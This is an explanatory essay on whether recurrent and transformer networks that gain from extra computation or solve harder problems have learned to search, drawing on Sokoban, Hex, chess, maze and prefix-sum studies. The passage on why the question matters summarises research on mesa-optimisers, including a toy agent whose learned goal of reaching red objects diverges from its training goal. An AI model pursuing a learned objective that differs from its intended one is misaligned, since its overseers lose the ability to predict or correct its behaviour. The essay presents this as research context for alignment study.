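# Extra computation and harder problems as evidence that a neural network has learned to search

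## What search is, and what it should look like from outside

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Numbers called weights determine what each layer does. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. At test time, the weights stay fixed and the network receives examples that were not in the training set.

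A feedforward network passes an input through each of its layers once, so it does the same amount of computation for an easy problem as for a hard one. A recurrent network applies one block of layers repeatedly, with the same weights, and feeds the block's output back in as its next input. Each application is a recurrent iteration, and the number of iterations used in training is the training depth. The design allows the network to run for more iterations after training.

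Some recurrent networks do better when researchers run them for longer, and some also solve problems larger or harder than any in their training. A person facing a difficult chess position similarly takes more time, trying out lines of play and dropping the bad ones. Researchers have therefore taken both abilities as outward signs that a network searches for its answers. Whether they are right depends on what counts as search and on what else could produce the same behaviour.

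### Search, lookup and iteration

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define search as a decision process that generates several possible plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. The plans can be fragments, and the evaluation can use a rough rule of thumb instead of an exact simulation. But the system must contain competing candidates and some mechanism that picks among them. The same applies when the candidates are answers, such as the digits that might fill a Sudoku cell.

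Having a plan is a weaker property than searching. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as just a sequence of future actions, so a driver who follows a memorised route has a plan without having compared any routes. Researchers can sometimes read a network's future moves from its internal state, alter that state, and see the moves change to match. Such an experiment shows that a plan drives the behaviour, but not whether the network compared that plan with any others.

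Lookup means producing an answer from stored associations in a fixed amount of computation, without working it out for the instance. Chess endgame tablebases are about as pure an example as exists. They store the precomputed result of every position with seven pieces or fewer (castling aside), more than 400 trillion positions, and a program that plays from one reads off the entry. *Searching for Search*, an essay on how one might detect search inside neural networks, uses chess openings to contrast lookup with search. One program could store a book of good opening moves. A far shorter program could look ahead through the consequences of each move and, in principle, make the same choices, but it would need more computation to run.

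A broad class of procedures falls between these. Iterative computation reaches an answer by repeating an update. Search is one kind, but many other kinds compare no alternatives. One example is computing prefix sums modulo two, where the input is a string of bits and the output gives, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0). The obvious method keeps a single running bit and flips it at every 1, so the input 1, 0, 0, 1 yields 1, 1, 1, 0. Each step has exactly one possible result, so there are no candidates to reject, yet a string twice as long takes twice as many steps.

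Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, used prefix sums, mazes and chess puzzles to test whether recurrent networks can learn a scalable method instead of memorising a mapping from inputs to outputs. That is a different question from whether the networks search, because a network could pass the prefix-sum test by tracking only the running bit.

People also disagree about what counts as search. *Searching for Search* gives natural selection and gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, as disputed cases, though both generate candidates and refine them using feedback. The essay adds that human chess players often reason about threats rather than complete lines of play, so a searching network might hold candidates that look nothing like solutions. A later reply, *searching for searching for search*, calls the project of locating search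 inside networks "conceptually fraught" and possibly not worth pursuing. Outward signs are appealing largely because of these difficulties, since researchers can run a behavioural test before anyone agrees on what the internal machinery would look like.

### The behavioural argument

Guez, Mirza and colleagues made the fullest case for using extra computation and harder problems to test whether a network has learned to search, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They trained recurrent networks on puzzles including Sokoban, a game where the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks had no built-in planning procedure or model of the game.

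Such a network does not plan under many textbook definitions, which require explicit look-ahead with a model of the environment. Guez and colleagues objected that these definitions describe the mechanism of planning and neglect its effect, which is foresight. If a deep network were trained to imitate a genuine planner with near-perfect fidelity, should a definition rule out that it is effectively planning? They took what they called a "behaviourist approach" and named three properties that an agent equipped with planning should exhibit, rather than defining planning by its inner workings.

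A planner should generalise across a combinatorial space, meaning a set of situations so numerous that any training set covers only a small fraction of them. A simple learned function will struggle to predict the value of every chess position, whereas a planner can work out the value of the current one. A planner should also learn from relatively little data, since the rules of chess are intuitively easier to learn than the value of every position. Finally, it should make good use of extra thinking time, which ought to matter most where mistakes are irreversible.

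Learning from little data is a property of training, so it gives only indirect evidence of what the finished network does with a given puzzle. Researchers can test the other two signs, solving harder problems and benefiting from extra computation, on a finished network with its weights frozen. Guez and colleagues tested their network on Sokoban levels with more boxes than any training level, and they also forced the agent to make idle moves at the start of a level. The network did well on both tests, and they concluded that it had learned an algorithm for approximate planning.

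The standard philosophical objection to this kind of argument is that two systems could match in all their actual and potential behaviour and still process information differently, a doctrine Block considers in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. If that is possible, no list of behavioural properties can define planning. Such properties can still be evidence of planning, because the objection concerns what is possible in principle and real networks have limited capacity. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has 1.29 million weights, and its training set held 900,000 levels with a median solution of 30 moves. That is roughly 27 million moves, or about twenty per weight. A network of that size would have difficulty storing even its training solutions move by move, let alone the solutions to levels outside the training set.

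### What a lookup table would do

A lookup table is a useful comparison because its behaviour is easy to predict. Once the program has found the entry, further steps return the same entry, so extra time cannot correct a wrong answer. A recurrent network that had only stored associations might even get worse with more iterations, because its repeated block could start to receive internal states unlike any from training.

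A lookup table has no answers to problems harder than those it was built from. A seven-piece chess tablebase is flawless for positions with up to seven pieces but has no entry for a position with eight. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks to compute prefix sums on 10,000 strings of 32 bits, out of about 4.3 billion possible strings of that length. A table built from those examples would contain no 40-bit strings, and a random guess at a 40-bit output would be right less than once in a trillion tries.

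No trained network is quite this rigid. Networks give similar outputs for similar inputs, so one that relies on stored patterns may well solve problems slightly harder than those it was trained on. Success on such problems is therefore only weak evidence of search, and success on much harder problems is stronger evidence.

### The two signs stated exactly

Let A(T, d) be a network's accuracy after T steps on problems of difficulty d, with its weights fixed. For a puzzle solver, T counts recurrent iterations. For a game-playing agent, T counts thinking steps, in which the agent sees the same observation again and its chosen action is not carried out. T₀ is the training depth or, for an agent, the usual amount of computation, and d₀ is the highest difficulty in the training set.

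- **Gain from extra computation:** A(T, d) rises above A(T₀, d) for some T greater than T₀, on the same instances.
- **Extrapolation:** A(T, d) stays high for difficulties d greater than d₀.

A network can benefit from extra computation without solving harder problems, or the reverse. A feedforward network may extrapolate a little to harder problems, even though it has no number of steps T to vary. A recurrent network may solve a few more puzzles of the familiar kind when it runs for longer, but still fail on every larger one.

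Schwarzschild and colleagues start from the observation that a person who can solve small mazes can solve much larger ones with the same techniques by spending more time. For a target accuracy of, say, 90%, T\*(d) is the smallest number of steps at which A(T, d) reaches that target. If the network works each problem out, T\*(d) should grow with d. This prediction is stricter than the two signs taken separately, because it specifies where the extra steps should help. Easy problems should need few steps, and hard ones should remain unsolved until the network has run long enough.

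*DART* (2026), a paper on training recurrent networks to learn algorithms, lists two ways to make a problem harder: enlarge it, or provide less information at the start, as when a Sudoku has fewer digits filled in. Larger instances have a bigger input, such as a 13×13 maze for a network trained on 9×9 mazes, while deeper instances have an input of the same size but need more rounds of reasoning. A network may handle one kind of increase and fail on the other, so a claim of extrapolation means little unless we know which kind it refers to.

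Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) report in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* that the usual explanation for success on harder instances is that the network has learned a scalable, iterative algorithm that converges to the solution. This explanation doesn't include candidates or selection among them, so concluding that the network has learned to search requires a further argument.

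### Why it matters whether a network searches

Interest in the question comes partly from AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights. If the trained network is also an optimiser, the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one that guided training.

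Their toy example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent could learn the objective of reaching doors or that of reaching red things, and it would behave the same way in training with either one. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent with the second objective will navigate competently to the red objects instead of the doors. The inner alignment problem is how to make the learned objective match the training objective. A table that stores a separate answer for every input can also give wrong answers, but it has no objective to pursue in a new situation.

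Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might favour search. Let P be the total optimisation effort available in training and N the number of distinct situations, each of which needs its own policy. Let x be the effort that the finished network applies to each situation as it arises, and f(x) the training effort it takes to produce a network capable of that. Each situation then receives

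(P − f(x))/N + x.

The first term, training effort spread over all the situations, shrinks as N grows. The second does not, so varied tasks should push training towards networks that do their computation at run time. They present this as a sketch with questionable simplifications. The argument also seems to favour run-time computation in general, including the running bit for prefix sums, so it gives no special reason to expect comparison between candidates.

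Evidence of search is therefore relevant to whether a network could pursue a goal of its own, but does not settle it. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough structure to expect coherent goals, but concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. They define an optimiser by its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour, so outward signs can only be indirect evidence of one. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without optimising anything. There is now more direct evidence in at least one case. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a Sokoban network of the kind Guez and colleagues designed, and concluded that it is a mesa-optimiser.

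### How much a sign can prove

A sign is evidence of search only to the extent that systems that do not search are less likely to show it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, an observation supports one hypothesis over another if and only if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. Suppose nine in ten searching networks would gain from extra iterations. If one in ten non-searching networks would also gain, the ratio is nine and the observation is informative. If eight in ten would, the ratio is about 1.1 and the observation is weak evidence of search, even if the gain is large.

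The second probability is hard to estimate because "this network does not search" covers many hypotheses. Both signs are improbable if the network uses lookup, but close to certain if it uses a procedure like the running bit, for which T\*(d) also grows with d. The same result can therefore be strong evidence against lookup but almost no evidence for search. How far it favours search on a given task depends on whether a procedure that compares no alternatives could also solve that task.

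## How systems known to search respond to more computation

How strongly either sign, improving with extra computation or coping with harder problems, suggests that a network searches depends partly on how often networks that search show it. Researchers can check this directly in systems that programmers built to search, or in which researchers later found something like search. Several of these systems lack one or both signs, so a missing sign doesn't rule out search.

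### Tree search with an adjustable budget

Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move by growing a tree of possible continuations. The root is the current position, and every other node is a position reachable from it. The program repeatedly walks down from the root to a position it has not yet examined, estimates how good that position is, and uses the estimate to update its evaluations of the moves that led there. Promising moves get more visits, and when the program reaches its computation limit, it plays the most visited move. In AlphaZero, a neural network guides the search by identifying likely moves and estimating who is winning. The network learns from games in which the program uses this search to play against itself. These programs are designed to search, and changing the number of nodes changes how much they do so.

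Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Every agent searched 64 nodes per move in training. Jones then let saved copies of some of the 9×9 agents search anywhere from 1 to 512 nodes. Because the training budget never varied, all the variation along a curve comes from search at test time, as *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) points out when refitting one of the curves. This makes the experiment a clean test of gain from extra computation, with T₀ equal to 64.

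Larger trees made the agents substantially stronger. Jones measured strength in Elo, a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win, and set perfect play at zero. Random play on the 9×9 board is rated about 2,000 points lower. As the search budget grows, an agent's rating follows a sigmoid curve, which is flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

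Search could also substitute for training. With ten times the training computation, an agent needed about a fifteenth of the test-time computation to play equally well. The study also found that ten times the training computation added about 500 Elo on the steep part of the curve. Together, these figures suggest that doubling the size of the search tree adds very roughly 130 Elo, enough to win about two games in three against the same network with the smaller tree.

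Search can be reduced no further than a single node, where the agent plays the move its network prefers. No amount of search can lift an agent above perfect play, so an agent with an extensively trained network has little to gain from a bigger tree, even though it runs the same search program as an agent with a weak one. Judging agents only by the size of this gain would wrongly suggest that the best ones search the least.

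Jones describes a toy model that reproduces one of the Hex results. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two times in three, which is close to the win rate of Hex agents with twice their opponent's computation. Jones says the match may be a coincidence, but the toy model has the essentials of search and shows why returns diminish. If the numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of n draws averages n/(n + 1). The average is about 0.91 for ten draws, and another ninety draws add only 0.08.

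The Hex agents also show that a system can search without being able to extrapolate to larger boards. Jones trained a separate fully connected network for each board size. Because a fully connected network only accepts inputs of a fixed size, one built for the 7×7 board cannot process a 9×9 position, however many nodes its tree search uses.

### Gains that stop early and gains that last for hours

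A system can also learn how to search instead of following a programmed search procedure. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) gives a Sokoban agent a world model, a network that learns to predict the result of each move. Before every real move, the agent makes a fixed number of imaginary ones. Each time, it picks an action for the model to simulate and decides whether to continue from the predicted position or return to the real one. It can go at most five moves deep. It also receives a running summary that includes how often it has tried each action and the average and best outcomes that followed. The agent is free to learn something like Monte Carlo tree search or to ignore the model altogether.

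Because the queries to the model are explicit, an observer can watch the agent plan. In one level, it simulated four continuations that pushed different boxes towards targets, then followed the third for its next five moves, probably because its predicted return was high. The trained agent tends to go back to the real position when a simulated line reaches a state it cannot undo. The agent searches in the full sense, since it generates several candidates, evaluates each and chooses among them.

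Chung and colleagues first took an agent trained with 20 steps per move (19 imaginary and one real) and changed the number of steps at test time, keeping its weights fixed. At the end of training, planning still improved the solving rate significantly. They also trained separate agents with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps and tested each at its own setting. Two steps were already much better than one, and ten gave the best performance, with no further gain from twenty. Chung and colleagues contrast this with the 2,000 simulations that Monte Carlo tree search needs to do well in Sokoban.

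The contrast is loose, since a Thinker step advances the model by a single move, while a tree-search simulation starts again from the root and may pass through many moves. The second experiment also compares different agents, so it does not show how one agent's accuracy changes with T. It does show how early additional search can stop helping. A likely reason is that the agent has learned which few continuations are worth simulating, which would correspond to good first draws in Jones's toy model. Anyone who compared only the agents with ten and twenty steps would see no benefit from more planning, and might wrongly infer that neither agent searches.

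Extra steps also do not help a system that cannot remember their results. When Chung and colleagues removed both the running summary and the agent's memory, the agent failed to learn to plan because it could no longer recall its earlier simulations.

At the other extreme, a search can keep solving more problems for hours. Guez and colleagues compared two ways of solving a hard set of Sokoban levels, all of which a capable agent had failed ten times in a row. A recurrent network playing on its own solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes. Levin tree search, which explores action sequences in an order guided by a learned policy, solved 94% but took 10 hours, at least twelve times as long.

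The policy guiding the tree search came from a smaller network than the one playing alone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding search to a given network. It still helps in interpreting the Thinker result. Both methods search on the same game, but one stopped improving after ten steps per move, while the other was worth running for most of a day. No particular size or duration of gain is typical of search.

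### Search inside a fixed number of layers

Feedforward networks have no step count to increase, and making a feedforward agent wait before its first move does not help. Guez and colleagues note that such networks cannot store partly finished planning from one time step to the next, so the same observation produces the same output again. Any search has to happen within a single pass through the layers.

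Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers that apparently learned to search. A transformer is a network that handles all the parts of its input in parallel and, at each layer, copies information between them through a mechanism called attention. Each network received a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) joined by arrows, along with a start and a goal. It had to output the next vertex on a path to the goal.

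The difficulty of a graph is its lookahead, roughly how far the network must look along the competing branches to tell which one is right. If P is the path to the goal and the Sᵢ are the other paths leading away from the start, the lookahead is

L = min(|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|).

Saparov and colleagues designed the training graphs so that shortcuts would not work and every lookahead was equally common. A six-layer transformer trained on lookaheads up to 20 answered almost perfectly on new graphs.

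They then altered individual attention weights to find which ones the answer depended on, and used the results to reconstruct the computation. For almost all the inputs they examined, they could explain the answer by a method they call path-merging. For each vertex, the network stores a set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If the set for vertex 1 contains vertex 3, and the set for vertex 3 contains vertex 5, then vertex 5 joins the set for vertex 1. A set can double in size at every layer, so the number of vertices the network can search can grow exponentially with its depth.

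Saparov and colleagues call this search. Under the stricter definition it is a borderline case, because the network rejects nothing while merging. It selects only at the end, when it has to output one neighbour of the start instead of another.

A transformer that has learned this method can still fail to extrapolate. One that Saparov and colleagues trained on lookaheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing beyond, even though the deeper problems had inputs of the same size. In principle, a six-layer network can easily perform five full doublings, which would cover 32 steps. But the network had more layers than its training problems required, so it could solve them without merging the largest sets available at each layer, and it often merged smaller ones. A network that relied on stored patterns and could extend them slightly would be expected to produce the same results.

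Larger graphs caused a separate problem during training. As the graphs grew, an eight-layer transformer became vanishingly unlikely to learn the task at all, and making the network bigger did not help. This result concerns how hard the method is to learn, not whether a network that has already learned it could apply it to a larger graph.

Depth can limit reach even when the merging is perfect. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, consider depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then backs up to try another. They prove that for every k ≥ 3, a transformer with k layers can carry it out while looking ahead

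1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

steps at each choice. Three layers give a horizon of 2 steps, six give 9 and ten give 129. The formula says what k layers are enough for, and a cleverer design might see further. But a network built this way has a definite horizon, and on problems that need a longer view it would have to choose without seeing the goal, although its search procedure was working exactly as designed.

Chess is a less artificial example. The engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a transformer with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the 15-layer transformer without the tree search. On difficult puzzles that the network solves, they could read its best move two turns ahead from its activations with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the activations on that move's target square made the network much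 less likely to play the right first move. These results establish that the network looks ahead, but they don't establish that it searches, because the study did not test whether it compares several lines of play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that in positions with two promising lines, corrupting the squares relevant to one often led the network to choose the other. Cruz could also detect information about future moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves. The information was only weakly detectable at that distance, which seems to be near the network's limit.

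A network may not play the right move even when its look-ahead finds it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, decoded the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Look-ahead operated normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safer moves over winning sacrifices and checks. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to weaken that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Tree search also solves such puzzles, given enough nodes, so extra computation helps the complete engine even though the network alone cannot use it.

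Each layer of the network has its own weights and may do a different job, so stopping after fewer layers is not a substitute for varying T. The network's playing strength rises steeply towards the end, from about 1,120 Elo three layers before the output to about 2,270 at the output. This rise shows that the later layers matter, but not that they continue a procedure the earlier ones began.

### What a missing sign rules out

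Suppose a recurrent network does no better when it runs for longer. A network that uses lookup would show this result, but so would one whose search has already found the best candidate it will find. If 95% of lookup networks and 30% of searching networks would show no gain, the result favours lookup by about three to one. Prior odds of about three to one in favour of search would cancel that evidence.

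A missing gain is more informative if the test uses problems the network still gets wrong, because a network close to perfect accuracy has no room to improve. Researchers should also test the network with fewer steps. The Thinker agents, for example, gained nothing from going beyond ten steps but did much worse with one. If a network is just as accurate after one iteration as after thirty, the other twenty-nine contribute nothing to its accuracy, and any search that affects the answer must happen in the first. A loss of accuracy with fewer steps is less informative, since a network that computes prefix sums by updating a running bit would also become less accurate.

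Failure on harder problems counts against a narrower claim, that the network has learned a method that scales to any size or depth. The network could still be running a search with a limited horizon, like the one Ma and Sojoudi construct, or a search that training has fitted to a particular range of problems. A sudden drop in accuracy at a certain depth would be some evidence of a limited horizon, but a network relying on stored patterns could fail just as abruptly. In Saparov and colleagues' transformers, researchers could distinguish the two only by examining the internal computation.

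## Recurrent networks trained on easy puzzles and run for longer

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested what later papers call a deep thinking network, which trains on small puzzles and then repeats part of its computation more times on large ones. A later version, trained only on 9×9 mazes, solved an 801×801 maze. On some tasks, these networks benefit greatly from extra computation and solve much harder problems than those they trained on. Both are possible signs of search, but one of these tasks has nothing to search through.

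### One block, applied many times

A deep thinking network has three parts. The embedding p turns the puzzle x into features, a list of numbers for each position in the string, maze or chessboard. The recurrent block r updates the features, and the output head h converts them into an answer. With m iterations of the block, the network computes

f(x; m) = h(rᵐ(p(x))),

where r²(z) means r(r(z)), and so on. In training, m has a fixed value such as 30, and the training procedure compares only the final answer with the correct solution. It gives no guidance about intermediate steps. At test time, researchers keep the weights and raise m.

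All the layers are convolutional, so each one computes new features for a position from the old features of that position and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights at every position. A larger maze therefore needs no new weights, whereas Jones had to train a separate Hex network for each board size.

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 32-bit strings and tested them on strings of up to 48 bits. They trained others on 50,000 mazes of size 9×9 and tested them on 13×13 mazes. For chess, they used puzzles from the site Lichess, which rates each puzzle by how well human players do on it. The training set held 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385, and the test set held 100,000 harder ones. An answer to a string or maze problem counted as correct only if every bit or pixel was right. In chess, the network had to identify both the piece to move and its destination.

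The paper also compares recurrent networks with feedforward networks that have the same number of layers but separate weights in each. The difference was small at equal depth. With 44 layers, recurrent networks solved 31% of 40-bit strings and feedforward networks solved 25%. With extra iterations, the recurrent networks solved more than 90% of longer strings, while feedforward networks with as many as 528 layers never solved more than 53% of 40-bit strings or 27% of 44-bit strings. Recurrent networks trained on mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 test set with 20 iterations and over 70% with 25. Extra iterations improved the chess results only modestly.

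Extra iterations helped only on the harder problems. On new strings and mazes of the training size, where accuracy was already above 97%, they lowered accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point. Easier problems also needed fewer iterations. Networks trained on 44-bit strings with ten iterations solved every 16-bit test string after four. T\*(d), the number of steps needed at difficulty d, should follow this pattern if a network works each problem out.

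Researchers can apply the output head after any iteration to see how an answer develops. On prefix sums, the early bits settled first and the later ones followed in order. In one maze, the output after four iterations showed two routes leading from one end, and later only the correct one. In one chess puzzle, the output gave weight to several squares for the same rook before settling on one. The maze and chess outputs resemble a shrinking set of candidates. They show which answers were still open at each iteration, but not whether the network evaluated those answers against each other.

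The reported accuracies also depend on a rule outside the network. Schwarzschild and colleagues read off an answer at every iteration and kept the one with the highest confidence. This rule is itself a small search, because it compares candidate answers and selects one. Some of the gain from running longer could therefore come from having more answers to choose from.

### Overthinking and two remedies

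A rule of this kind was useful because running a network for longer can also make its answer worse. One maze network had the correct path after seven iterations, kept it for one more, and had a few pixels wrong by the ninth. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this problem overthinking and propose two remedies.

One is recall. The original design receives the puzzle only at the start, so any detail that the block distorts is gone for good. With recall, the block receives the puzzle again at every iteration. If φₖ stands for the features after k iterations, the update becomes

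φₖ = r([φₖ₋₁, x]),

where the brackets mean that the network joins the features and the puzzle together.

The other remedy, the progressive loss, changes the training. The procedure runs the block for a random number of iterations, n, and treats the resulting features as a new starting point. It then runs k more iterations, also a random number, and adjusts the weights using only what happened in those k. Because the starting point varies, the network cannot rely on doing something special at, say, the fifth iteration. It has to learn an update that improves a partial answer whenever it is applied. A weight α sets the balance between this loss and the ordinary one:

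L = (1 − α) L(full run) + α L(progressive).

Bansal and colleagues trained their networks with at most 30 iterations and then tested them on much larger problems. The table gives the best average accuracy each kind of network reached at any number of iterations. The chess networks were trained on the 600,000 easiest puzzles, and the chess results in the table are for the next 100,000.

| Network | 512-bit prefix sums (trained on 32) | 59×59 mazes (trained on 9×9) | Slightly harder chess puzzles |
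|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Recurrent, no remedy | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Progressive loss only | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Recall only | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Both | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

Recall made the large jumps in puzzle size possible. Adding the progressive loss brought accuracy on prefix sums above 97% after about 200 iterations, roughly half as many as recall alone needed. On mazes, it raised average accuracy from 83% to 97% and made results much more consistent between training runs. Accuracy also stayed level as the iterations continued, so these networks needed no rule for picking the best iteration.

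With 2,000 iterations, the maze networks solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201. In 20 of the 26 failures, only one of the 166,464 pixels was wrong. On chess, the two remedies together raised accuracy by only about four points, and either one alone raised it nearly as much. Accuracy on much harder puzzles levelled off, and Bansal and colleagues did not explain why.

A network may find the right answer and then lose it as it keeps running. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers, which apply one transformer block repeatedly, to give an answer at the 32nd loop. The networks were always right at loop 32, but only 61% of the time one loop later and 22% at loop 64. This training had checked only the answer at the last position of each input. When Zhou and colleagues instead checked a randomly chosen position during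 training, the networks kept 99.8% of their final answers at loop 64. A low score after many iterations is therefore poor evidence that a network never worked out the answer, and researchers need to look at how accuracy changes across all iterations.

### Restarting from another maze

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the later iterations respond to the puzzle or just continue a fixed routine. They ran a network on maze B for 50 iterations, long enough to solve it, then gave the resulting features to the network as its current state while the recall connection supplied maze A. A network without recall has no access to maze A and keeps the solution to B. Networks with both recall and progressive loss solved maze A in every case, taking about 29 iterations on average, compared with 22 from a normal start. Networks with recall but no progressive loss solved maze A in 97% of cases.

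Other kinds of damage gave similar results. When Bansal and colleagues added random noise to the features after the first iteration, networks with recall still solved all the mazes, while those without it solved none. Setting the features to zero after 50 iterations erased the answer, but networks with recall found it again. These networks could also correct a finished answer after the researchers moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start.

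These results are strong evidence against the idea that the network looks up an answer and then repeats steps that change nothing, because the block keeps adjusting the answer until it fits the puzzle. Bansal and colleagues interpret the swap as a test of whether the network continually compares its solution with the problem. Such a comparison would be one part of search, but a network can correct errors without generating alternatives. For example, a thermostat returns a room to the set temperature from above or below without evaluating a range of temperatures.

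In a related test on prefix sums, the researchers let a network solve a 48-bit string and then flipped one input bit. This reverses every bit of the correct output from that position to the end, so an earlier flip leaves the network more bits to correct. Recovery time fell linearly as the flipped bit moved towards the end of the string, as it would if a correction travelled along the string at a steady speed.

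### The task with nothing to search

Networks trained on prefix sums show both signs of search about as strongly as they could on any task. They were trained on 32-bit strings, and their accuracy on 512-bit strings rose from near zero to 97% as they ran for more iterations. But the running-bit method solves the task without comparing alternatives.

Unlike prefix sums, chess puzzles are usually solved by comparing what follows from each legal move, and a position may offer dozens. If search produced the two signs, chess should show them more strongly than prefix sums, but it shows them most weakly. Accuracy falls from about 94% on new puzzles of the training difficulty to about 83% on slightly harder ones, and extra iterations do little to close the gap. Accuracy peaked at iteration 32 without remedies, just past the training depth of 30, and at iteration 29 with recall alone.

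In prefix sums, the bits settle in order from the start of the string, and the recovery times fit a correction moving steadily along it. Both observations are expected if the network uses the running-bit method. A network could also solve the task by an unnecessary search, for instance by guessing the running bit halfway along the string and checking the guess later, but explaining the observations that way would require extra assumptions.

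Zhou and colleagues have more direct evidence from a closely related task. Their networks simulate Mealy machines, which read symbols one at a time and look up each next state and output in a table. The running bit is a Mealy machine with two states, and the machines in their study had four, six or eight. In networks that learned inputs of up to 32 symbols, the answer at position k first appeared at loop k. The researchers took the internal vector at position 8 after loop 8 and replaced it with the vector from another input that had led to a different state. At all 24 later steps, the state and output then matched those for the other input. This happened in all 237 usable pairs in each of ten networks.

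That is strong evidence that a single current state drives the rest of the computation. Networks of the same design can also extrapolate. Zhou and colleagues trained one group with a varying number of loops, and it gave the correct final answer for 93% of 64-symbol inputs when it ran for 96 loops. They did not perform the swap on that group, so the evidence about mechanism and extrapolation comes from differently trained networks.

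Chess is the weaker half of the comparison. Schwarzschild and colleagues concede that a puzzle's rating, which reflects how people perform, may be a poor measure of how much computation it needs. Chess is also the only one of the three tasks in which harder problems don't have larger inputs. Success on larger inputs depends on whether the update works the same way at every size. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) treats that question separately from what additional iterations contribute. The chess networks could still be searching, since a searching system can fail to improve with more time. The chess results show only that a task that seems to require search doesn't reliably produce these signs of it.

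The prefix-sum result does not depend on the chess result. Trained networks can show both signs at nearly full strength on prefix sums, where search has no role, so the signs are almost no evidence of search on tasks like this one.

### How far information can travel

There is a second reason why prefix sums reward extra iterations, and it follows from the size of the convolutional filters. Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, give the filter size for every network of this family as three positions for strings and 3×3 for images. Each layer can therefore carry information only one position in any direction. A block with recall has five layers, four in the original block and one that merges the puzzle back in. The embedding adds one more and the output head three. (The total matches Bansal and colleagues' own count of 10,004 layers for 2,000 iterations.)

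After m iterations, an output can depend only on inputs up to 5m + 4 positions away. The last output bit of a 512-bit string depends on the first input bit, which is 511 positions away. A network that solves the string must therefore satisfy

5m + 4 ≥ 511, so m ≥ 101.4.

The network needs at least 102 iterations, whatever algorithm it has learned. With fewer, the first bit cannot affect the last output. Since that bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the network will get the last output wrong half the time. At the training depth of 30 iterations, information can travel only 154 positions.

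Any network of this design that solves more than half of 512-bit strings must therefore gain from running beyond its training depth. Success on these strings and the gain from running longer are thus not independent evidence, and counting them separately would overstate the case for search or any other explanation.

The same calculation accounts for most of the growth in T\*(d). Schwarzschild and colleagues' original block has four layers, so its reach is 4m + 4. A 44-bit string therefore requires at least ten iterations, the number they used in training. A 16-bit string requires at least three, and their networks solved those strings in four. Distance alone predicts nearly the same numbers of iterations here, even though needing more steps for harder problems looks like a sign of working things out.

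A network must be able to carry information across the whole string to solve the puzzle, but that ability is not enough. The feedforward network with 528 layers could carry information across a 44-bit string many times over, and it still failed on most strings of that length. Schwarzschild and colleagues use comparisons like this to argue that their recurrent networks had learned a process that extends beyond the training problems. That conclusion is sound, and keeping a running bit is such a process.

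On an 8×8 chessboard, by contrast, a single iteration is enough for any square to affect any other, so further iterations add no reach. This may partly explain why they help so little.

Mazes are harder to interpret. The image of a 201×201 maze is 408 pixels wide, and information can cross it in 81 iterations, far fewer than the 2,000 that Bansal and colleagues used, though they may have run the network for longer than it needed. *DART* gives a better figure for smaller mazes. Its best networks first produced a fully correct 31×31 solution after 94 iterations on average, by which time information could have crossed the image more than twice. Much of the computation must therefore do something other than carry information across the image. The network might be comparing routes or following a winding corridor one step at a time, and these figures are not enough to tell which.

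### Why more iterations help some networks and harm others

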